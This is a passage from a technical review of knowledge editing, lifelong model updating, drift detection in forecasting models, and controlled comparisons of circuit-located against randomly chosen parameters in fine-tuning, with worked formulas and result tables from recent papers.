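Many of these success rates also come from tests that help the model. Yang and colleagues took questions that language models had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers and asked the questions again. On Llama 2 7B, six editing methods succeeded in 38.5% of cases on average, while such methods score about 96% on standard tests. Each edit started from the original model, so accumulated edits did not cause the drop.

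One reason is teacher forcing. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola", the usual test supplies "Horacio" before checking whether the model predicts "Coppola", even if the model would have begun with a different name. The test also cuts the output off at the length of the right answer. When Yang and colleagues let Llama 3 8B continue until it stopped by itself, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. The edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it endlessly or added something false.

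The average success rate across methods and models was only 9.3% with 1,000 edits in sequence. ROME and MEMIT never exceeded 0.2%. A fine-tuning method called FT-M reached 40.5%, but its edited models correctly answered at most about a fifth of unrelated questions. *EtCon* (2025) follows each local edit with reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, which makes it a less purely targeted method. It reports better results under realistic testing and remained stable over 3,000 edits.

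The same check is necessary for a forecasting model that uses its own predictions as inputs. An edit may look accurate when the test supplies the true demand at seven, but fail when the model has to predict demand at eight from its own forecast for seven.

### Half a million changes from Wikidata

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, built a test called WikiBigEdit from real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. They compared successive snapshots from February to July 2024 and extracted every fact that was new or changed. After filtering out ambiguous and badly formed entries, they used a language model to turn the rest into 506,035 question-answer pairs, grouped by date into eight batches. Further questions test rewordings, unrelated facts and combinations of two new facts.

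They applied the updates to five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and examined the first 10,000 updates on Llama 2 more closely. There, ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred updates. WISE, which keeps its edits in separate copies of weights, avoided collapse, but the model's accuracy drifted back to its level before any updates.

Retrieval did best. Thede and colleagues stored the new questions and answers, and for each test question they gave the model the two closest matches. Accuracy was 78.6% on reworded questions and nearly perfect on the original ones, which is unsurprising because those were stored with their answers. Answering took at most twice as long. Retrieval helped little when a question required two facts, because the search found both in only about 10% of cases.

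Continued fine-tuning with LoRA also beat the editing methods, without adding computation when the model runs. It worked well for about the first 100,000 updates, but accuracy then declined, eventually to its original level or below. Merging the old and new LoRA weights after each batch largely prevented this decline. Thede and colleagues interpolated between the two sets with a weight of 0.25, much as Brown and colleagues moved a model's weights only part of the way to their edited values. With merging, the model learned more slowly at first but overtook plain fine-tuning after about 100,000 updates, and later training sometimes improved its answers to earlier questions.

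The comparison leaves out AlphaEdit and its successors, so it does not rule out targeted edits at this scale. Many of the Wikidata changes also added old facts, such as the name of Omar Khayyám's doctoral advisor, rather than replacing outdated answers. But the result sets a demanding baseline, because neither retrieval nor LoRA requires locating a fact in the model. A retrieved answer can still conflict with what the model learned earlier, so *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) combines retrieval with a step that makes the model's original answer less probable. The paper reports better results than existing methods for long sequences of edits.

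### Changes that are not a list of facts

Language also changes in ways that nobody can write down as a list of corrections. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, treated a period as a direction in the space of all a model's weights. They fine-tuned a model on text from one year or month and subtracted the original weights:

time vector = fine-tuned weights − original weights

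A time vector is made by fine-tuning a model on text from one period. Adding it to the original model improves performance on text from that period. Vectors for neighbouring periods were more alike, and interpolating between two vectors gave models that did better on the periods in between without further training. These results give some support to the idea that gradual change has a simple form. But a time vector changes weights throughout the network, and it requires the fine-tuning that a targeted edit is supposed to avoid.

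In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used circuit analysis to find "temporal heads", attention heads that language models use to recall facts tied to a particular year. Disabling these heads made the models worse at recalling such facts but had little effect on their recall of facts that do not change with time or on general question answering. Adjusting the heads' values could also change a model's answer to a question about a given year.

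The heads are therefore a good example of a located component with a fairly specific effect on time-dependent knowledge. But both experiments changed activations rather than parameters, and steering a model from one year to another mainly helps if it already knows both answers. Steering cannot supply the name of a prime minister elected after training. Similarly, a forecaster might be able to switch between the summer and winter mornings it has learned, but it could not switch to a lockdown morning if its training data had none.

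### Correcting a forecaster from outside

Lee, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts*, use newly arriving data to correct the forecasts of a large pretrained model without changing the model itself. Their method, AdapTS, adds a small linear forecaster, refits it every 200 time steps and averages the two forecasts:

combined forecast = w × (large model's forecast) + (1 − w) × (small model's forecast)

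The weight w, which is the large model's share, depends on recent and long-run errors. In the basic form, each model's share is proportional to e^(−ηL), where L is its accumulated error and η sets how fast the weights respond. With η = 0.5 and accumulated errors of 6 for the large model and 2 for the small one, w is e⁻³/(e⁻³ + e⁻¹), or about 0.12. If the large model becomes more accurate again, its share recovers without anyone having to undo an edit.

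AdapTS improved all five large forecasters that Lee and colleagues tested, on every data set and at every forecast length. On electricity consumption 96 steps ahead, it lowered the scaled error of one model, Chronos, from 1.015 to 0.961. Each update took 0.38 seconds on two ordinary processors, about 2,500 times faster than fine-tuning another of the models, TTM, as data arrived. AdapTS was also more accurate than fine-tuning on the data sets used for that comparison. However, the large models had not been trained on most of these series, so some of the gain probably came from learning each series' particular patterns, which would have helped even without a shift.

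### Telling lasting drift from noise

Any method that learns from recent errors can mistake a few unusual days for a lasting change. Suppose demand at seven in the morning varies around its mean with a standard deviation of σ, and the mean has moved by δ. Leaving the forecast alone gives an expected squared error of σ² + δ². Editing it to match the average of n independent mornings gives σ² + σ²/n. The edit therefore helps on average only if

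δ² > σ²/n

In the earlier example of five mornings, an edit therefore helps on average only if the change exceeds the standard error of 0.45 gigawatts. If nothing has changed, the edit raises the expected squared error by 20%. Unnecessary edits also count toward the number the network can tolerate. Correcting each hour of the day separately, every day, would take 8,760 edits a year, more than Llama 3 tolerated with AlphaEdit.

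Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta (2026), in *Black-Mamba*, first separate drift from changes that the inputs already explain. A daily cycle is not drift if the model knows the hour, and neither is high demand in a cold week if it knows the temperature. Their system then waits until errors persist. It keeps a running score

uₜ = λuₜ₋₁ + sₜ

where sₜ measures how surprising the latest error is, with an average of zero when nothing has changed, and λ is between 0 and 1. The system updates only when u reaches a threshold τ. With λ = 0.9, a single surprise of 1 fades to 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. If a surprise of 1 arrives every day, the score climbs towards 10.

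A higher threshold makes false alarms less likely but delays detection. If surprises stay between −1 and 1 when there is no drift, the chance of a false alarm on any given day is at most e^(−τ²(1 − λ²)/2), according to Soriano and colleagues' formula. With a threshold of 5, that chance is at most 9.3%, and the method detects the daily surprise of 1 after seven days. With a threshold of 8, the chance is at most 0.2%, but detection takes 16 days, about half of the first month of a lockdown.

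In artificial series with known drift, Black-Mamba made 52% as many updates as a version that updated at every step, and achieved 98.9% of that version's reduction in squared error. The updates changed a small LoRA module at the output, leaving the rest of the forecaster frozen. The benefit was much smaller on real data. Soriano and colleagues found material drift in only two of their eight real data sets, exchange rates and road traffic. On exchange rates, the average squared error was 0.761 both with Black-Mamba and with no updates, and 0.766 with updates at every step, so selective updating avoided a small increase in error but did not restore any accuracy.

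Only comparing forecasts with new demand readings can show that the morning pattern has changed. Activation patching can show which components carry information about the hour of day, but it would give much the same result whether the pattern was out of date or still correct, so localisation cannot replace this test.

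## Controlled comparisons of located and randomly chosen parameters

An engineer who knows that the morning pattern has changed still has to choose which weights to train. The random controls described so far give mixed results on whether localisation improves that choice. Zhao and colleagues' circuits for chains of facts outperformed random connections by more than 50 points, but in Lee, Hwang and colleagues' unlearning experiments, random value vectors did better than located ones. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare located and random parameters in ordinary fine-tuning, nearly all in language models.

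### Scoring the connections

Many of these studies locate components with edge attribution patching or a close relative of it. An edge is a connection from one component, u, to a later one, v. The method estimates the effect of patching each edge from a gradient. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the score as

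s(u→v) = (x_u − x′_u)ᵀ ∂L/∂x_v

Here x_u is u's output on the ordinary input, x′_u is its output on the contrasting input, and L is the output of interest. The last factor is the gradient of L with respect to v's input. Suppose u outputs 3 at seven o'clock and 1 at noon, and each extra unit reaching v adds 0.5 gigawatts to the forecast. The edge's score is then (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1 gigawatt. A few passes through the network score every edge at once, and the highest-scoring edges form the circuit.

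The estimate can miss an edge. Suppose v outputs 0 when its input is below 2 and the excess over 2 otherwise, and u outputs 1 on the ordinary input and 3 on the contrasting one. Patching would change v's output by 1, but the gradient at 1 is zero, so the score is zero. A common variant averages the gradient along the path between the two inputs. Here the average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 between u's outputs gives the correct change of 1.

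Researchers then check the circuit's faithfulness by running the network with only the circuit intact:

F = (y_circuit − y_contrast)/(y_full − y_contrast)

If the full network forecasts 30 gigawatts at seven and 40 at noon, and the circuit alone forecasts 32 at seven, F is (32 − 40)/(30 − 40) = 0.8.

### Whether a circuit holds on other data

A circuit found on old data is a doubtful guide to an edit if a slightly different sample would have produced another circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, describe this as a common fault. A circuit found from photographs of crocodiles on land may work poorly for crocodiles in water. Their remedy wraps around any search method:

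1. Delete examples at random from the data set and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this many times and count how often each component appears in the circuit.
3. Keep the components that nearly always appear, exclude those that hardly ever do, and make no decision about the rest.

The method deletes each example with probability p and requires a component to win more than a share τ of the votes. Its certified decisions then stay the same under any r changes to the data set, where r is ln(1.5 − τ)/ln p, rounded down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5, so a researcher could add, remove or replace any five photographs without changing a certified decision. This guarantee holds at a confidence level chosen in advance.

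In one image classifier, the certified circuit for "African crocodile" kept neurons that respond to teeth and left out one that responds to birds. On images that differed from the source data, such as corrupted or unusual ones, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary circuits and used up to 41% fewer neurons. Components that stay in the circuit when the examples are resampled seem more likely to carry over to new data. But the guarantee holds only when a handful of examples are swapped, whereas a distribution shift replaces all of them.

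Overlap between circuits is also easy to misread. Seth and colleagues rediscovered circuits on different samples of the same task in six language models, and pairs of circuits shared 80–92% of their combined components. In at least one of those models, Llama 3.2 1B, the circuit included 371 of 528 components. Two random selections of that size would share about 54%, so much of the 83% overlap reported for that model would be expected by chance. In GPT-2 Small, a gradient-free search method found a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.89 on two tests, but none of its top 15 components was among the attention heads that earlier researchers had identified for the same behaviour. GPT-2 Small apparently has more than one set of components that can produce this behaviour.

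*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) relays the related warning that two circuits with high overlap may not be equally faithful, and adds that a good average can hide failures on individual inputs. Some circuits fail even without a shift. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits on variants of the task they came from. Of 59 circuits found by basic edge attribution patching, each containing 5% of the network, 17 scored below 0.3 even on their own variant. A low score for such a circuit on shifted data would not be evidence that the shift had any effect.

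### 800 located components against 800 random ones

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested whether a circuit found before training is a good guide to what should be trained. Their components were single weight matrices in an attention head or a feed-forward block. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on five tasks that included arithmetic, Boolean expressions and judging the sentiment of a sentence. At the same time they trained it to keep its answers to OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. They compared three ways of training:

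- all the parameters;
- the 800 components in the task's circuit, roughly a fifth of the total;
- 800 random components, with the same proportions of attention and feed-forward matrices.

Training only the circuit worked clearly better than training all the parameters, but not substantially better than training the randomly chosen set. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gain came from training fewer parameters, which makes it easier to serve two tasks at once.

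They then varied the number of components from 500 to 4,000. Arithmetic accuracy stayed between 71% and 76% with circuits and between 72% and 75% with random sets. The circuit beat the random sets by about two points at 3,000 to 3,500 components, but a circuit that large covers nearly 80% of the candidates, which is not far from training the whole model.

The arithmetic runs show little about which set of components better protects other abilities, because accuracy on OpenBookQA, which offers four answers per question, was 24–27%, about what guessing gives. The paper is also unclear on how much the model learned. It reports that arithmetic accuracy never rose above its starting level, but elsewhere lists arithmetic among the tasks that began below 40%. The lack of a gap between located and random components does not depend on either figure, and it held over five random seeds.

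### Circuits that change during training

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the circuit shifts to different components during training. They tracked each edge's effect on the output through training and added up the absolute changes, a sum they call circuit distance. Attention components usually changed much more than feed-forward ones. When the model learned to continue a repeated sequence, the distance was 1.65 for attention and 0.84 for feed-forward components (in units of 0.00001). For two sets of factual questions, it was about 1.2 and 0.4. Pronouns were an exception, with 0.89 and 0.95. If the circuit does shift, freezing components outside the original circuit hinders training.

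Circuit distance cannot distinguish moving from strengthening, however. Suppose two edges have effects of 0.4 and 0.1. If they swap values, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and it is also 0.6 if both grow by 0.3 and nothing moves. Strengthening is a serious possibility because several earlier studies found that fine-tuning often reinforces existing circuits instead of building new ones. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) cites three of these studies as the reason for its method.

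Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They identified the circuit in a fully fine-tuned model, then went back to the original model and trained only those components. Arithmetic accuracy was substantially higher than when they trained the circuit found in the original model. This suggests that some sets of components are better to train than others, and that the original circuit was a poor guide to them. However, the method doesn't save the engineer from fine-tuning the whole model, because that is how the better components are found.

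The same account might explain why localisation has looked better in fact editing and unlearning, since facts depend heavily on feed-forward blocks, whose circuits change less. Chen and colleagues tested this by removing two abilities from the model, hazardous biological knowledge and the continuation of repeated sequences. For biology, training the circuit scored 73.6% on their measure of forgetting, against 71.6% for training random components. For repeated sequences, the scores were 95.5% and 95.2%. The gap is larger for the factual task, as predicted, but two points is weak support for the account. The account also doesn't explain Lee, Hwang and colleagues' result, since those facts were in feed-forward blocks too.

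### The same comparison on a yes-or-no reading test

Seth and colleagues ran a similar test with CircuitKIT, their software library for finding and using circuits. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 500 examples from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and tested it on 300 others. In each run they trained the top 30% of weights by some ranking, a random 30%, or all of them. The table shows accuracy in percent and, in the last three columns, perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text less well, and it was 11.05 before training.

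| Ranking | Accuracy: ranked | Random | All | Perplexity: ranked | Random | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask learned by training (IBCircuit) | 69.7 | 66.7 | 67.7 | 12.1 | 11.7 | 14.2 |
| Edge attribution, averaged gradient | 67.0 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 12.0 | 13.9 | 20.6 |
| Edge attribution, basic | 65.3 | 65.7 | 68.3 | 14.1 | 13.8 | 22.0 |
| Taylor score, which uses no circuit | 69.0 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 11.6 | 13.9 | 20.6 |

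The best circuit beat its random control by three percentage points, or nine questions out of 300. With that many questions, the standard error of a single accuracy near 67% is 2.7 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Over 16 combinations of ranking and model, the average difference was −0.001, a tenth of a point in favour of the random sets. Partial tuning had a real benefit for perplexity, but tuning random sets did too. Freezing 70% of the weights protected the model regardless of which weights were frozen.

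Each combination had only one random seed, so a small advantage for circuits could have gone unnoticed in any one of them. Before training, the model scored 41.3% in this set-up, below the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions, but 75.5% in a standard evaluation of the same test. Much of what it learned in training may therefore have been the answer format, which it could learn through changes to almost any large set of weights.

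Location mattered a great deal when Seth and colleagues deleted components instead of training them. When they removed 30% of the same model's components, it kept 98.6% of its accuracy on BoolQ if they used the learned mask to choose what to remove, and 51.9% if they chose at random. Training can work around a poor choice, whereas deleting a component destroys whatever it did. Even with deletion, rankings with more faithful circuits tended to preserve less accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.78 across ten rankings), though that figure comes from one model, one task and one seed.

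### Predicting the circuit before training

If the useful circuit appears only after training, perhaps a short trial can reveal it. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, a follow-up by the same lead researcher, proceed as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on 1% of the training data, once through, at 1% of the usual learning rate. The change in the weights, Δθ, shows the direction in which training is heading.
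2. Measure how each component's attribution score responds to a small change in the weights, both at the starting point and at a point K times further along that direction.
3. Average the two rates, multiply by the distance and add the result to the present score.
4. Repeat with ten values of K, average the predictions, and train the components with the highest ones.

In symbols, with E for the attribution score and S for its gradient with respect to the weights,

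predicted E = E(θ) + ½[S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

Suppose a component scores 0.1 now, and its score would rise by 0.01 per trial-sized step at the start and by 0.03 per step at K = 40. Its predicted score is 0.1 + ½ × (0.01 + 0.03) × 40 = 0.9. A component that matters little now can therefore rank near the top.

The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy on multiple-choice arithmetic. For the first column, Chen, Zhu and Wang trained 20% of the individual weights. For the second, they gave each weight matrix a larger or smaller LoRA module according to its rank, and the random control kept the same mix of sizes.

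| What determined the trained parameters | Individual weights | Weight matrices with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 15.66 | 71.83 |
| Chance | 43.77 | 76.41 |
| Circuit of the original model | 55.83 | 83.52 |
| Circuit after the trial run | 87.16 | 99.60 |
| Predicted circuit | 98.79 | 100.00 |

These are the largest gaps between located and random parameters in any of the fine-tuning studies. Even the original circuit beat random parameters by 12 points, unlike in the earlier paper. The trial run alone produced most of the improvement, though it fell behind the full prediction as the sums got longer. On Boolean expressions, when the researchers trained individual weights, the original circuit did no better than random weights (87.49% against 88.31%), while the predicted circuit reached 98.51%.

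Three details weaken the result. The arithmetic questions have seven options, so guessing gives 14.3%, and a fully fine-tuned model that scores 15.66% has learned almost nothing. A 7-billion-parameter model should be able to learn two-digit sums from 10,000 examples, so the training settings probably suited partial tuning better. An earlier method that combines circuits with LoRA also reached 98.60%, and Chen, Zhu and Wang acknowledge that LoRA itself may explain much of the success on such narrow tasks.

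The best range for K depends on the task. The researchers found it by comparing predictions with the circuit of a fully fine-tuned model, even though the method is supposed to make full fine-tuning unnecessary. They also trained a small network to predict K, again using fully fine-tuned models as the reference.

Third, the predictions were not very accurate. On four other tasks, only 28–36% of the top 50 predicted components were in the top 50 of the fully tuned model. The figure was 18–24% for the original circuit and 18–22% after the trial run. If the trial run helps by identifying the final circuit, its top components should have overlapped with that circuit more than the original circuit's did. It may instead pick out weights that training can usefully change, whether or not they belong to the final circuit.

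### Correcting errors in mathematical reasoning

Prakash and colleagues worked on a skill their models partly had, solving the school mathematics problems that GSM-Symbolic generates from templates. A model that gets one of these problems wrong can often solve it on another attempt. Their method first looks for the word at which a wrong solution goes wrong. In a problem about absent pupils, a Gemma model had written "6 girls were absent, but". It went on to the correct answer if the next word was "the", but not if it was "no".

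The method then searches for components that favour the right word. It learns a mask that doubles the output of some attention heads and feed-forward neurons, with a penalty on the number selected. It then trains only the selected components. The control skips the mask and trains every component on the same pairs of words. The table gives accuracy in percent on new problems from the same templates.

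| Model | Untouched | Located components | All components | LoRA on full solutions | Share of components located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 85.0 | 0.17% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 57.9 | 1.59% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 74.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 79.7 | 0.44% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.9 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 74.6 | 0.25% |

Training under 2% of the components matched training all of them, which is good evidence that a small change can correct a flawed skill. The main results do not include a random set of the same size, so we cannot tell from them whether the mask found the right components. The mask also did not consistently protect other abilities. With a cruder method of finding the decisive word, Gemma 9B lost 0.4 points on a general-knowledge test with the mask and 4 points without it. With the better method, it lost nothing on that test, with or without the mask.

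Finding the right word to train on improved accuracy more than finding the right components. Replacing the cruder method, which picks the first word where two solutions differ, raised the smaller Gemma model's accuracy with the mask from 44.0% to 52.5%. Finding the right word helped even when training could change every weight.

### When random placement fails

Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, found a case in which a random choice is useless. Of the two thin matrices in each LoRA module, B and A, they fixed A at random values, started B at zero and trained only 10,000 to 100,000 entries of B. For comparison, the full set of LoRA modules in their smaller models has about 20 million parameters. They chose the entries at random or by the size of the average gradient over a few examples:

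score of entry i = |(g₁ᵢ + g₂ᵢ + … + g_Nᵢ)/N|

where g_kᵢ is the gradient on that entry for example k. The score is high when most examples push the entry in the same direction.

They tried this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on correct answers, and with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers and learns from the rewards they earn. The table gives accuracy in percent.

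| Model and task | Untouched | Random entries | Entries chosen by gradient | All of LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, supervised, general instructions | 53.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, supervised, general instructions | 70.9 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, reinforcement, school mathematics | 9.5 | 9.8 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reinforcement, harder mathematics | 53.6 | 55.2 | 74.8 | 74.6 |
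| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, reinforcement, harder mathematics | 43.6 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 50.8 |

The difference comes from how consistent the gradients are from one step to the next. In supervised training, successive gradients on mathematics problems had a cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.85, so nearly every weight kept moving the same way. In reinforcement learning, the similarity was close to zero. A weight that receives 100 pushes of size 1 in the same direction moves by 100. If the pushes have random signs, it typically ends up about 10 from where it started, in no useful direction. If 60 pushes point one way and 40 the other, it moves by 20. When most weights receive random pushes and only a few receive pushes that favor one direction, a small random set of weights will include almost none of those few.

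This helps reconcile the earlier results. Chen et al. and Seth et al. both used supervised training on a large share of the weights, and a random set should do well under those conditions. An engineer updating the electricity forecaster from meter readings would be in the same position. But if the readings are few and noisy, the gradients will agree less, and the choice of weights might matter more.

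The gradient score locates weights without explaining what they do. Like the relative gradient norm in surgical fine-tuning, it measures where training would tend to change the model, and it needs no contrasting inputs. Chen and colleagues found that circuits identified by gradient-based methods changed less during training than circuits found by other searches. So the best evidence that location matters in fine-tuning comes from methods only loosely connected to interpretability.

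### The right place may lie outside the circuit

Activation patching and gradients measure different things. Patching identifies the components that produce the present output, so it cannot identify components that contribute nothing to that output. LoRA is the extreme case. Its B matrix starts at zero, so patching the added modules before training would not change any output. Training them can still raise accuracy from 9.5% to above 60%.

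An invented forecasting network shows how this could matter after a shift. One of its signals is 1 at seven o'clock every day, and its weight of 8 adds 8 gigawatts to the forecast. Another is 1 at seven o'clock on weekdays only, and its weight is 0 because it isn't needed yet. People then start their weekdays later, so the correct contribution at seven falls to 5 gigawatts on weekdays but stays at 8 at weekends.

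| Weights trained on whole weeks of new data | Everyday signal | Weekday signal | Forecast on weekdays (correct: 5) | Forecast at weekends (correct: 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Everyday signal, the old circuit | 5.86 | 0 | 5.86 | 5.86 |
| Weekday signal only | 8 | −3 | 5 | 8 |
| Both | 8 | −3 | 5 | 8 |

Patching would correctly show that the everyday signal carries the seven o'clock pattern. Training only that signal's weight gives the best single compromise, which is still wrong every day. The exact correction uses the idle weight. The first gradient is equally large on both weights because both signals are 1 whenever there is an error, so a gradient score would at least include the idle weight.

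The everyday weight would be the right one to change if demand had fallen on all seven days. An old circuit is therefore a good target when the new pattern depends on the same distinctions as the old one, and a poor target when the new pattern depends on a distinction that wasn't useful for the old one. This problem is separate from that of a circuit moving, since the old weight in the example keeps its value and function.

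### New tasks and shifted versions of old ones

Most of these experiments teach the model a skill it lacks or has barely learned. *Beyond Static Interpretability*, for example, defines its problem as a task on which the current model performs poorly. Searching for the circuit behind a skill the model lacks is bound to give a misleading result. The forecaster, by contrast, already has a well-trained circuit for the morning rise, but the output that circuit should produce has changed.

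Chen and colleagues' measurements suggest that the difference matters. The circuit distance of the attention components was between 0.89 and 1.12 for tasks on which Mistral-7B already scored above 70%, and between 1.35 and 1.89 for tasks on which it started below 40%. The circuits changed somewhat even when the researchers trained only on examples the model had answered correctly. In the follow-up paper, the best values of K were also small for tasks the model could already do, so the predicted circuit stayed closer to the current one.

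Localisation before training may therefore be a better guide after a shift than these null results suggest. But in the comparison of 800 components, the model already did well on three of the five tasks (pronouns, sentiment and resolving ambiguous sentences), and Chen and colleagues report no clear advantage for the circuit on those tasks either. They were also training on more of the same task. None of these studies compares located with random parameters under concept shift, so the closest evidence is still from fact editing.

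A comparison on shifted data would also need a stricter control than most of these. Surgical fine-tuning showed that the best block to train depends on the kind of shift, so a circuit in the right block could beat a random set spread over the whole network even if its exact components did not matter. Drawing the random components from the same layers, in the same proportions, would separate the effect of the layers from the effect of the components. Each method would need repeated runs as well. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, eight runs of each method give a standard error of 0.5 points for the difference, so a true gap of one point would only just be detectable.

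### What localisation costs

Computing time depends mostly on the search method. On GPT-2 Small, Seth and colleagues needed 66 seconds to find and evaluate a circuit with edge attribution patching, and 3,322 seconds with an older method that tries removing edges one at a time. Searches with the averaged gradient took from 86 seconds on GPT-2 Small to 366 seconds on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Sehanobish and Lovering's gradient score took under 10 seconds, less than 0.5% of the time needed for supervised training.

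The time needed for localisation makes it less favourable for larger models. Chen, Zhu and Wang timed several methods on models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters and found that localisation time grew faster than model size, while fine-tuning time rose gradually. Partial tuning also makes up less of the localisation time than one might expect from the number of frozen weights, because each training step still runs the whole network forward and carries gradients back to the earliest trainable layer.

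Preparing the inputs can take more effort than the search. Edge attribution patching compares two inputs position by position, so the two must be the same length. When Seth and colleagues built pairs from a table of 334 harmful and harmless requests, they had to discard 69 for this reason. Prakash and colleagues had to generate a right and a wrong solution to each problem and then restart the model from successive points to find the decisive word.

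A forecaster avoids most of this work, since changing the timestamp gives a contrasting input of exactly the same length.
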